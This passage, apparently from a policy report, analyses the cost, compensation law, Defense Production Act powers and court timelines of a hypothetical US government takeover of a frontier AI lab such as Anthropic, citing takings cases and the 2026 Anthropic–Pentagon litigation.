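| None | 17 months | 24 months |

If Anthropic kept all its revenue and the proceeds of the share sale, it would have about $5 billion left at the end of 2030. After that, its existing commitments average about $30 billion a year, which is less than its revenue. In the worst case, the first year would cost about $81 billion. That would leave $51 billion of the September cash, which would last about five more months because the commitments rise in the second year. Including the share sale, Anthropic could wait four times as long as Biden waited for the 2024 package. The money would run down faster if suppliers demanded early payment and more slowly if revenue kept growing.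 By October, sales had already reached a rate of $80 billion a year, according to Sacra.

A poorer lab could run out of money before Congress acted. With the same bills but only $30 billion in cash, it would last between four and five months without revenue. It could make the cash last longer by delaying payments or giving up some of its chips, but having fewer chips would slow its research. Officials who wanted to avoid an interruption would therefore have to check a lab's cash balance before setting a takeover date.

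A long funding gap might leave even a rich lab short of chips years later. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. If Anthropic couldn't sign new contracts for six months, its current training would continue, but some of the chips it wanted for 2028 or 2029 might arrive late or go to a competitor. Its existing contracts would reduce the effect, since they already provide for much more spending over the rest of the decade.

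### Could the government be a better source of money?

The federal government can usually borrow more cheaply than any lab. In recent years it has paid roughly 4 to 5 percent on ten-year debt, about half the rate on Broadcom's credit. If Anthropic used all $42 billion of that credit and the Treasury replaced it at 4.5 percent, interest would fall by about $1.9 billion a year. Part of that saving wouldn't be real, because taxpayers would take on the risk that Broadcom now charges for. Cheaper credit also wouldn't speed up research at a lab that could already afford all the chips it could get.

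A quick government guarantee could save more time than a low interest rate. In September 2008, three days after a large money-market fund announced losses, the Treasury promised to protect investors in such funds, backed by up to $50 billion from a reserve that Congress had created in the 1930s to stabilize the dollar. The run on the funds soon slowed, and the Treasury never had to pay a claim. An early promise to honour a lab's leases might calm its suppliers in the same way. But Congress later barred the Treasury from using that reserve to guarantee money-market funds again, and nobody has set up an equivalent for AI. Officials would need to get the authority before a takeover, and investors would see from this that one was coming.

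The argument for public money is strongest when private money is already disappearing. In the market failure that Schneier and Sanders imagine, investors would leave with or without a takeover, so their departure wouldn't be a transition cost. If a lab was a month away from switching off its chips, even a slow and badly organized federal rescue could leave it with more compute than it would have had otherwise. In late 2026, by contrast, investors had just given Anthropic $81 billion, so a government takeover then would have driven away money that was still coming in.

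## How much would the government owe the owners?

At the share price of early December 2026, the government would owe Anthropic's shareholders about $2.2 trillion for the whole company, or $1.1 trillion for half of it. A year of temporary control could cost anything from very little to more than $200 billion, because no court has set a rent for a company like this. Most of this would only move money from taxpayers to shareholders, but attempts to avoid paying could slow the work.

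### What counts as just compensation

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts define public use broadly, so owners could hardly object that a national AI project doesn't qualify, and would mostly argue about how much they are owed.

Fair market value is the price that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that this can only be "a guess, as well informed as possible" about a sale that never happened. Owners get nothing extra for their attachment to the property or for any special use the government has in mind. Even if the president believed that a lab would decide the next war, the government would owe only what investors would pay for it.

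The government often owes no compensation for a rule that restricts a business without taking it over. Courts consider what kind of action the government took, how much it cost the owner, and whether it upset expectations that investors had reasonably relied on. A government that halted private training by cornering the chip supply might therefore owe the labs nothing, despite doing them enormous damage.

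### Weights, code and chips

Most of a lab's secrets would count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use one company's safety data to assess a competitor's pesticide. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data. The Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets if state law treats them as property, and that a company loses this property once the government lets others use the secret, even if the company can still use it.

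Weights and unpublished code fit this description well, since labs keep them secret and rivals would gain from having them. A government that copied a lab's weights and gave them to another company couldn't avoid paying on the grounds that the lab still had the originals. If the copy stayed inside a secret government project, the lab would keep its advantage over competitors, so it might receive much less.

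Monsanto could claim compensation for only some of its data, depending on what the government had promised when the company submitted it. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so using data submitted in those years could be a taking. The law gave no such guarantee for later data. It allowed the agency to reuse that data after a time, and Monsanto had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell pesticides.

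The same reasoning could weaken a lab's claim to compensation for models it had already shared with the government, whether under a promise of early access like Anthropic's in June or under a law like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. If officials used those models only as the published terms allowed, the government might owe nothing for them.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limits how far Congress could take that approach. A price-support programme had required raisin growers to give up 30 percent of one season's crop without payment. The Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects movable property as fully as land, which would cover any chips and servers that a lab owns. It also held that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit that the government could trade for a free share of the crop. The justices distinguished raisins from pesticides, which are dangerous.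 Officials would no doubt argue that AI models are more like pesticides, and they could cite the labs' own warnings about the dangers.

### A running business

In November 1942 the Army took over the Kimball family's laundry in Omaha and ran it for more than three years, with most of the 180 employees and one of the owners as manager. The family had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year and $45,776 for unusual wear on the machinery, but nothing for the lost customers. The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the family could also claim for the customers if it could prove that a buyer would have paid for them.

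When the government takes only a building, it doesn't normally pay for the business inside, because the owner can move the business elsewhere. The Court made an exception for cases in which the government takes over a business to run it, or leaves the owner with no way to continue. The exception matters for a lab because physical property is a small part of its price. If officials took only Anthropic's weights, code and chips, a court would probably still make the government pay for the whole business. Officials might argue that the shareholders still owned a company and could start again, but the shareholders could do little with it when the staff worked for the government and few chips were for sale.

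For a temporary seizure, the Court set compensation at the rent the owner could have obtained. It rejected the Kimballs' request to be paid for the fall in the laundry's value during the seizure. Rent might not cover a lab's losses if a year of military work left it a generation behind its rivals. The owners would probably argue that a year-long seizure is effectively permanent in an industry where models lose their value within months.

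The government may also have to cover losses it causes while in charge. In 1943 it seized coal mines to end a strike. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made it pay one mine's owner $2,241, the part of the operating loss that came from a wage increase during the seizure. Justice Stanley Reed, whose vote decided the case, treated profits and losses during a seizure as only one factor in a fair award. If half of Anthropic's revenue disappeared during a year of government control, the company would lose about $47 billion, based on its compute commitments and the other costs assumed earlier. The owners could claim any part of that loss they could trace to the government's decisions.

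### Contracts and rented chips

The government would not owe compensation for contracts that merely lost their value. During the First World War, the Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. The government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for 1918, so Omnia could not get the steel. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel and not the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. Under that rule, a government that claimed all of a chipmaker's output would have to pay the chipmaker but not the labs that had ordered the chips. Businesses that had built products on Claude would also have no claim if the government cut off their access to it.

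Taking over a lab's lease is different, because a lease is property. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the government took part of a warehouse for about a year from a tenant whose lease ran longer than that. The U.S. Supreme Court let the tenant use its moving costs as evidence of what the space was worth. But in *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), a tenant whose lease ended automatically when the government took the building had no claim.

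Suppose a lab pays $1.25 billion a month for a cluster that would now rent for $1.5 billion. The lease is then worth $250 million a month to whoever holds it. If the supplier could cancel on 90 days' notice, as SpaceX will soon be able to do with Anthropic, the lab could count on only three months of that benefit, or $750 million. If the lease had a clause ending it on seizure, the government would owe the lab nothing for it.

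### Why the price would be hard to agree

Anthropic's value more than doubled in about six months, by the higher of two sets of published figures. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The November offer price of $83 a share implied a value of $1.5 trillion (The Business Times, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*, 2026). On the first day of trading, its value reached $2.01 trillion and closed at about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

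Anthropic's shares traded at about $120 on December 3, but published valuations of the company differed by more than $600 billion. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gave $1.57 trillion, which implies about 13 billion shares. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gave nearly $2.2 trillion, or about 18 billion shares. The smaller count may leave out non-voting shares held by Anthropic's business partners, or shares that staff have yet to earn. A full purchase would normally have to account for both, so $2.2 trillion is the safer figure.

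Compensation normally depends on the property's value on the day of the taking, so the date alone could greatly change what the government owes. A seizure on December 3 would have cost about $700 billion more than one at the offer price two weeks earlier.

Officials could also argue that the share price is too high. Anthropic's public offering covered 1.127 billion shares, about 6 percent of the larger count, and nobody knows what the rest would fetch if their owners all tried to sell. The price also depends on profits the company has yet to make. In August, when investors were hoping for a $2 trillion valuation, Dina (2026) calculated in *Anthropic IPO* that this was 43 times the company's last disclosed revenue. At October's sales rate, $2.2 trillion is still more than 27 times revenue.

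A simple formula shows how sensitive such a valuation is:

$$V = \frac{P}{r - g}$$

*V* is the company's value, *P* is next year's profit, *r* is the annual return that investors require, and *g* is the annual growth rate of profit, which the formula assumes stays the same forever. With a profit of $100 billion, a required return of 10 percent and growth of 5 percent, the company is worth $2 trillion. Growth of 4 percent reduces that to $1.67 trillion, and growth of 6 percent raises it to $2.5 trillion. Experts for the two sides could easily disagree by a percentage point, and since Anthropic was still making an operating loss in the third quarter, they would have to guess the profit as well.

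The threat of a seizure can lower a company's share price. In the earlier example, a one-in-five chance of a cheap takeover cut the share price by 8 percent, or $176 billion for a company otherwise worth $2.2 trillion. Courts generally ignore price changes caused by the planned taking, so that the government can't make property cheaper by threatening to take it. But they do count ordinary political risk, and a judge would have trouble separating fears of a seizure from fears of closer scrutiny, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reported after the midterm elections.

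The government's own demand can raise prices too. During the Second World War, its need for ships pushed up the price of tugboats, and in 1942 it requisitioned one. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could not claim the part of the price that the government's need had added. If Anthropic's shares jumped because investors expected a government buyer, a court would probably exclude the jump from compensation. It might also exclude a rise in chip rents that a government project had caused. The rule would exclude little of Anthropic's current value, because most of its revenue comes from private businesses.

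### What staff could claim

Employees who already own shares would get the same price as other shareholders. It is less clear what the government would owe for shares that employees will receive only if they stay. Contracts can be property under the Takings Clause, as the Court noted in *Monsanto*, so employees could argue that the government had taken theirs. But *Kimball Laundry* limits compensation to value that one owner could transfer to another, and employees generally can't sell shares they haven't earned. An employer can also usually dismiss them before they earn the shares. Officials might also cite *Omnia* to argue that they had taken the company, not anyone's employment contract.

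When one company buys another, the buyer often converts unearned shares into cash that staff receive on the original dates. Suppose an engineer owns $5 million in shares and would earn another $3 million over two years. A government that followed this practice would pay her $5 million immediately and the other $3 million over the two years if she stayed. If it paid only the legal minimum, it might save the $3 million but lose the engineer. Some employees' contracts may give them all their shares at once when the company changes owner. Those employees would have a stronger claim to payment for their unearned shares, but less reason to stay.

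### The bill for Anthropic

The table uses a value of $2.2 trillion for Anthropic and shows the May value of $965 billion for comparison. It assumes that a year's rent would be 10 percent of the company's value, roughly the return that shareholders in a risky business might expect. Interest is 4.5 percent for one year, about what the Treasury pays to borrow. The last column includes the interest and allows for a court setting the value 10 percent too low or too high.

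| | At May's value | At December's value | One year's interest on December's value | Range with interest and a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full purchase | $965 billion | $2.2 trillion | $99 billion | $2.07–2.53 trillion |
| Half the shares | $483 billion | $1.1 trillion | $50 billion | $1.03–1.26 trillion |
| One year's control | $97 billion | $220 billion | $10 billion | $207–253 billion |

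The Kimballs received 6 percent interest, which would come to $132 billion a year on a full purchase. The government could avoid most of this by immediately paying what it estimates it owes. If only the last $220 billion remained in dispute, a year's interest would be about $10 billion.

The rent is the least certain figure. The Court suggested in *Kimball Laundry* that a year's use of a company's customer base might be worth whatever those customers would have added to that year's profit. For a company that is losing money, the rent could then be close to nothing. The owners would reply that nobody would lend out a $2.2 trillion company for free, and that Anthropic is spending heavily now to earn more later.

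Owning half the ordinary shares would not give the government control. Anthropic's filing describes a special share, held by a company of the founders, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust elects most of the board. Officials could argue that the special share and the trust's shares are worth nothing because they carry no right to profits, while the founders could argue that control of a $2.2 trillion company is worth a great deal. A court would have little to guide it in setting a value, because nobody trades such shares.

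Buying all of Anthropic would cost nearly a third of what the federal government spends in a year, though the government would also acquire the company's roughly $210 billion of cash and investments. The loss to taxpayers would depend on how much of the business survived. If customers and staff left and the company was worth half as much a year later, the government would have lost about $1.1 trillion.

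Taking over several labs would cost far more. Anthropic was the first major AI lab to list its shares, so OpenAI had no market price at the time. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* expected OpenAI to be valued at more than $1 trillion when it listed. ABC News put SpaceX, which owns xAI, at about $1.95 trillion. Buying all of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX would therefore cost more than $5 trillion. A government that wanted only xAI would pay less, but someone would first have to value it separately from the rest of SpaceX.

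### Could the government avoid paying?

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would obtain the shares through a one-time tax of 50 percent, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) reports that the shares would go into a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, partly as direct payments to Americans. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business, and the fund would own half of the AI business only.

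If Anthropic had 18 billion shares, it would issue another 18 billion to the fund. Each existing share would then represent half as much of the company, and a price of $122 would fall to about $61. Existing shareholders would lose $1.1 trillion without compensation.

The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that this would be unconstitutional. He reasons that stock is private property, that seizing it is confiscation, and that taking half of someone's house is still a taking. He wrote this before Sanders published the bill's text. The Washington Examiner also calls the word "tax" a euphemism for confiscation.

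The best defence of the tax comes from *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the two law professors whose idea the senator adopted. They argue that a tax doesn't have to be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. Shares, like shells, are ordinary articles of commerce. This argument has some force, because Congress can impose heavy cash taxes without compensating anyone. A company that owed $1.1 trillion in cash would have to sell a huge number of shares to pay it, so a tax in shares might even be easier on the company.

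However, the oyster case is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the oysters had belonged to Maryland before anyone harvested them, as the Supreme Court explained in *Horne*. The raisins in *Horne* belonged to the growers, and Anthropic's shares have likewise never belonged to the public. No law makes the public a part-owner of a model because the lab trained it on public writing. Supporters may still have a good moral argument that the public supplied what the models learned from, and the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* justifies the tax by pointing to the books, videos and conversations used in training.

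The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable for an industry concentrated in California. The bill seems designed to avoid this by taxing "systemically important AI activity" instead of property (Thomson Reuters, *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*). A court might accept that the tax is on an activity, but a one-time transfer of half a company's voting stock is so similar to the raisin programme that Somin probably has the stronger argument.

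Even a lawful tax could cause practical problems. Under the bill, the government would also get half of any new shares, including shares issued as pay, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). To give a researcher $1 million in new stock, a lab would have to issue $2 million. Selling shares to pay for compute would dilute existing owners twice as much as before. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, quotes him as wanting Americans to be able to slow AI down, so speed is not his aim. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Its chances have improved since the Democrats won both houses in November, though President Trump could still veto it.

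Without a constitutional amendment, the government could not avoid paying the owners by confiscating their companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, writes that the owners "should get nothing" and suggests using the Defense Production Act to take the companies. But the part of the Act that allowed requisitions lapsed in 1953, and no statute can override the Takings Clause, so the owners could sue for the purchase price. In wartime the army may destroy property without payment to keep it from an enemy, but that exception would not cover a lab the government wanted to use.

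A purchase after a market collapse, as Schneier and Sanders imagine, would be lawful and much cheaper. If Anthropic's shares lost 90 percent of their value, the company would cost about $220 billion. A large AIG shareholder sued over the shares that the government took in the 2008 rescue. In 2015 a judge ruled that officials had exceeded their powers but awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worthless without the rescue. An appeals court later rejected the shareholder's claim on other grounds. But a crash may never come, and waiting for one would give up any speed that an earlier takeover might have gained. If officials caused the crash themselves, a court might make the government pay the pre-crash price.

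Companies can also transfer shares to the government by agreement. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, report that the Trump administration has announced shareholding deals with more than two dozen companies. Its stake in Intel, which it obtained while winding up a Biden-era grant, had grown fivefold in value by July 2026. But a healthy lab is unlikely to give up control on such terms.

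### Does compensation cost time?

The government can take property first and pay later, so compensating the owners doesn't have to delay the work. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court ruled that the lower court should not have stopped the agency from using the data, since the company could sue for money afterwards. A compensation suit could last for years while the lab kept training models, as long as the government had legal authority for the takeover.

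A negotiated purchase would be slower if Congress had to approve $2.2 trillion before the government could take ownership. Compensation could also delay research if Congress gave the project one fixed budget for everything. If paying shareholders left less money for chips, the project would have to train smaller models or wait. A 10 percent error in valuing Anthropic would be $220 billion, about three times what the company has committed to spend in the year from October 2026, mostly on compute.

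Paying the owners too little would probably do more harm than paying too much. Researchers own a large part of the company, so a confiscation or a 50 percent stock tax would cut their wealth along with the investors'. Investors in other labs would expect the same treatment and hold back money for compute. The government would save most of the purchase price, but it would lose some of the people and private funding it needs to build the next model.

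## Could lawsuits stop or delay a takeover?

A court could stop a takeover that the president ordered without Congress's approval, possibly within weeks. If Congress had passed a law authorizing the takeover, the owners could probably do little more than sue for compensation, and the government would keep the lab in the meantime.

The owners would ask an ordinary federal court to stop the takeover by ruling that the government had no power to act and ordering officials out. They would seek payment separately in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't hand back a company. That court can't hear a claim while the same owner has a suit over the same events pending elsewhere, so the owners would normally finish the case over control before suing for money. They would have six years to file the money claim.

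### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading case on presidential seizures is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills hours before steelworkers were due to strike. The companies' lawyers went to court that night, but a judge refused the next day to block the seizure. On April 29 another judge granted an injunction ordering the government to stop, which an appeals court suspended a day later. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard arguments on May 12 and 13, and ruled 6–3 against Truman on June 2.

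The government therefore held the mills for almost all 55 days between the seizure and the final ruling. While the case was pending, the Supreme Court barred Sawyer from changing the workers' pay or conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. A court today might leave officials in charge of a lab but forbid them to dismiss its managers, give its weights to another agency or merge it with a rival. The lab could keep training models, but the changes meant to speed up its work would have to wait.

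Later courts have relied mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

1. Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger will usually lose.
2. Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it. The president has to rely on his own constitutional powers, and the result depends on the circumstances.
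3. The action conflicts with the will of Congress. The president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had already passed laws on when the government could seize property, and Truman hadn't followed any of them. The government told the Court that the procedure in one of these laws, the Defense Production Act, was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

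A president who seized a lab on his own authority would probably be in the same category. Congress let the Act's requisition power lapse in 1953, and the owners would cite that as evidence that Congress no longer wanted presidents to have that power. One of the other laws that Truman ignored, the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president order military goods from a plant and take over the plant if the owner refuses to supply them. But it covers only goods for the armed forces or the nuclear programme, and a commercial AI model would hardly qualify. A lab could also avoid seizure by filling the order.

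### How far the Defense Production Act reaches

The president would have a better chance in court if he could point to a statute that was still in force. The obvious candidate is Title I of the Defense Production Act, as long as Congress renews it before it expires on December 11. On February 24, 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he might use the Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. He never carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on that use of the Act.

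The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the government's right under Title I of the Act to go to the front of the queue for an existing product is well established. Title I also lets the president make companies accept contracts and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary, but courts have hardly tested these broader powers.

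If the Pentagon had demanded Claude without the contractual limits on its use, each side would have had a reasonable argument. Officials could have argued that they were asking for the same model on different terms. Anthropic could have argued that the limits were part of the service and that it did not sell Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

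An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because the result looks more like a new product. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that if Congress wanted to make companies supply things they don't normally make, the Act should say so clearly. The regulations also let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. But some federal agencies read the Act as covering products a company doesn't normally make, and the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

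Judges have recently been sceptical when presidents claim sweeping economic powers from vaguely worded laws. Rozenshtein cites the Supreme Court's decision against President Trump's emergency tariffs. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat a lab's choices about how a model behaves as expression, which is unsettled. In 2016 a judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The government would have a stronger case against a lab, because the law it used against Apple only fills gaps in courts' powers, while the Defense Production Act explicitly allows compulsion.

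The government's best argument for ordering a new training run may be that a new military model is something Anthropic already makes. Since March 2025 the company has supplied Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Title I gives weaker support for running the whole lab. An order under it specifies what a company must deliver, but the company still chooses its managers, its methods and the rest of its research. Officials would have to argue that the power to allocate "facilities" covers those choices, and the Act's exemption for employment contracts would weaken that argument. Without a new statute, a court would probably uphold an order for early access to a model, might uphold one for a custom model, and would probably reject a complete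 takeover.

A lab that received a legally doubtful order would probably obey under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and ask a court for temporary relief. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes grant such relief within days. He also points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone made Anthropic give in.

### Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon

The litigation that followed Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon is the best recent evidence of how quickly courts act when the government and a frontier lab are in conflict. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic accepted most of the changes but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military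 contractors from doing business with it. On March 3 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems.

Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in Washington, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws and challenges to them go to different courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction 17 days later, on March 26. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency order to suspend the injunction, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's entire justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum, written after two of them had been taken. Lin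 also noted that Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act only days earlier, which would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

An improvised takeover could fail in similar ways. Officials who seized a lab without notice would need evidence of an emergency that left no time for the owners to respond. If the seizure followed a public quarrel, the lab's lawyers would call it retaliation.

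Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products, which was the claim that most resembled *Youngstown*. She held that the company hadn't shown that he had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority, and that accusing a president of going beyond a statute isn't by itself a constitutional claim. Deciding what agencies buy is a much more ordinary use of power than seizing a lab, so the ruling doesn't mean that a president could do that. But a president who relied on the Defense Production Act might be harder to defeat in court than Truman, who relied on no statute.

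But Anthropic lost the Washington case. On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing the military's AI purchases during an active conflict. They heard arguments on May 19, asked for more written arguments, and ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25, 200 days after Anthropic had sued.

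The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a national security risk in the Pentagon's systems (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case and warned that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower meaning.

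Anthropic's case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to take it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

Lin's injunction blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under one law, but the designation under the other law stayed in force. On March 6 the Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and that period ended on September 2, three weeks before the appeals ruling. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. Winning on rehearing wouldn't bring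 that business back, because even Lin's injunction left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Courts have been too slow to prevent the effects of some other government actions. The June order that made Anthropic withdraw its newest models lasted 18 days, about as long as the company had needed to win its first injunction. The emergency tariffs stayed in force for about a year before the Supreme Court struck them down.

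A seizure would hurt a company far more than losing military contracts, so a judge would have a stronger reason to stop the seizure immediately. The government would also have a stronger reason to ask the judge to wait, especially if it said a foreign rival was about to overtake the United States.

### What a new statute would change

If Congress passed a law authorizing the takeover, the president would be in the strongest of Jackson's categories. The owners would then find it much harder to argue that the president had no authority. They could still argue that the law itself was unconstitutional, for example because it punished one company by name or retaliated against its views.

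As in *Monsanto*, a lawsuit also couldn't stop a takeover merely because the government hadn't paid yet. In January 1974, a new law provided for transferring bankrupt north-eastern railways to a new company, Conrail. The railways' creditors objected that they might not receive enough, and in June a lower court blocked parts of the plan. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in December because the creditors could sue the government for any shortfall. Conrail took over the railways on April 1, 1976, more than 15 months after the ruling, so the case didn't delay the transfer.

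Congress can also limit courts' power to issue injunctions. In 2008 it let a federal agency take control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as their conservator, a kind of temporary manager, and barred courts from restraining the agency in that role. Government lawyers cited this provision in Anthropic's case, Anthropic didn't respond, and Lin excluded the agency's work as conservator from her final injunction.

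The 2008 law that let the government take control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bars courts from restraining the conservator's use of its powers. A similar clause in a law on AI labs would block many suits over how officials ran a lab. Courts would probably still hear constitutional claims, as the Supreme Court did in Collins v. Yellen, a 2021 case about the two mortgage companies.

### How long suits for money take

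In November 2011, AIG shareholder Starr International sued over the government's rescue of the company. It sought about $40 billion at trial. Starr won a ruling in 2015 but received no damages, then lost on appeal in 2017. The case ended in March 2018, more than six years after it was filed, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. The government had sold its last AIG shares in December 2012, before the trial began.

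In 2012 the government changed the terms of its rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac so that the Treasury received nearly all the companies' profits. Shareholders sued in 2013, claiming an unconstitutional taking, and finally lost in January 2023. That August, a jury awarded a separate group of shareholders $612 million for breach of contract. By then the government had controlled both companies for almost 15 years.

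The Conrail valuation was quicker. Penn Central, the largest of the bankrupt railways, settled in late 1980 for about $2.1 billion including interest, more than four years after it handed over its lines.

These companies were all in deep trouble, so the outcomes are weak evidence of what the owners of a thriving lab would win. The durations are a more useful guide, and a dispute over a $2.2 trillion company could easily last five to ten years. The government did not have to give up control in any of these cases while the parties argued about money.

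A slow payment could still affect the research. An engineer whose savings were mostly in Anthropic shares might resent waiting six years for the money, and could earn more at another company.

### Paying first and arguing later

For land, the government already has a procedure called quick-take. Under the Declaration of Taking Act of 1931, officials file a declaration in federal court that describes the land, and they deposit the amount they think it is worth. The government owns the land as soon as both steps are done. The judge decides when the previous owner has to leave, and the previous owner can usually withdraw the deposit while arguing for more. If the court later sets a higher price, the government pays the difference with interest.

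The 1931 Act doesn't cover companies, and even for land the government needs another law that authorizes the taking. But nothing in the Constitution limits taking property first and settling the price later to land. Under the Conrail law, which worked in a similar way, a special court ordered the transfer and settled the price afterwards. The railways received Conrail shares and government-backed certificates instead of cash.

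Congress could declare that all of a lab's shares would belong to the Treasury from a set time. Taking the shares would keep the company and its leases intact and make clear to staff and suppliers who was in charge.

The deposit would be the difficult part, because an honest estimate for Anthropic would be about $2.2 trillion, which officials couldn't spend without an appropriation. Congress could let them deposit Treasury bonds instead, or omit the deposit and let the owners sue for compensation. The takeover would still be lawful without a deposit, as long as the owners had a reliable way to get paid.

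### A possible timetable

The table estimates how a contested takeover might go, based on the cases above. The time runs from the day officials take control.

| Time | The president acts alone | Congress has passed a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | Officials need little time | Congress takes between two weeks and many months to pass the law |
| First week | The owners sue, and a judge may halt the takeover | The government becomes the owner, and the former owners sue |
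| Weeks 2 to 4 | A judge rules on an injunction, which a higher court may suspend | A judge probably refuses an injunction |
| Months 2 to 12 | Higher courts decide whether the takeover was lawful, and the government probably has to return the lab | Higher courts probably uphold the law |
| Years 2 to 10 | The owners sue for losses during government control | The courts set a price or the two sides settle |

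Acting without Congress could waste the most time, even though it looks faster. If the government held a lab for two months and then lost in court, the owners would get the lab back with fewer researchers and perhaps fewer customers, and the government would have gained little. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A seizure would presumably frighten more customers.

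A lab could keep training models while the government waited for a statute, but researchers and investors would have months of warning, and some would leave before the takeover.

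## How long did earlier government takeovers disrupt the work?

Nobody has nationalized a frontier AI lab, so evidence on how long a takeover disrupts work must come from other organizations. In five earlier cases, the disruption ranged from none that outsiders could see to about two and a half years. Work recovered quickly where the staff stayed and nobody could cut off essential supplies.

### American railroads, 1917 to 1920

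When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, its railroads were private companies that competed for freight. By December, so many loaded cars were waiting near the eastern ports that other trains couldn't get through. On December 28, President Wilson took control of nearly all the major railroads, using a power granted by a 1916 army funding law. He put the treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge.

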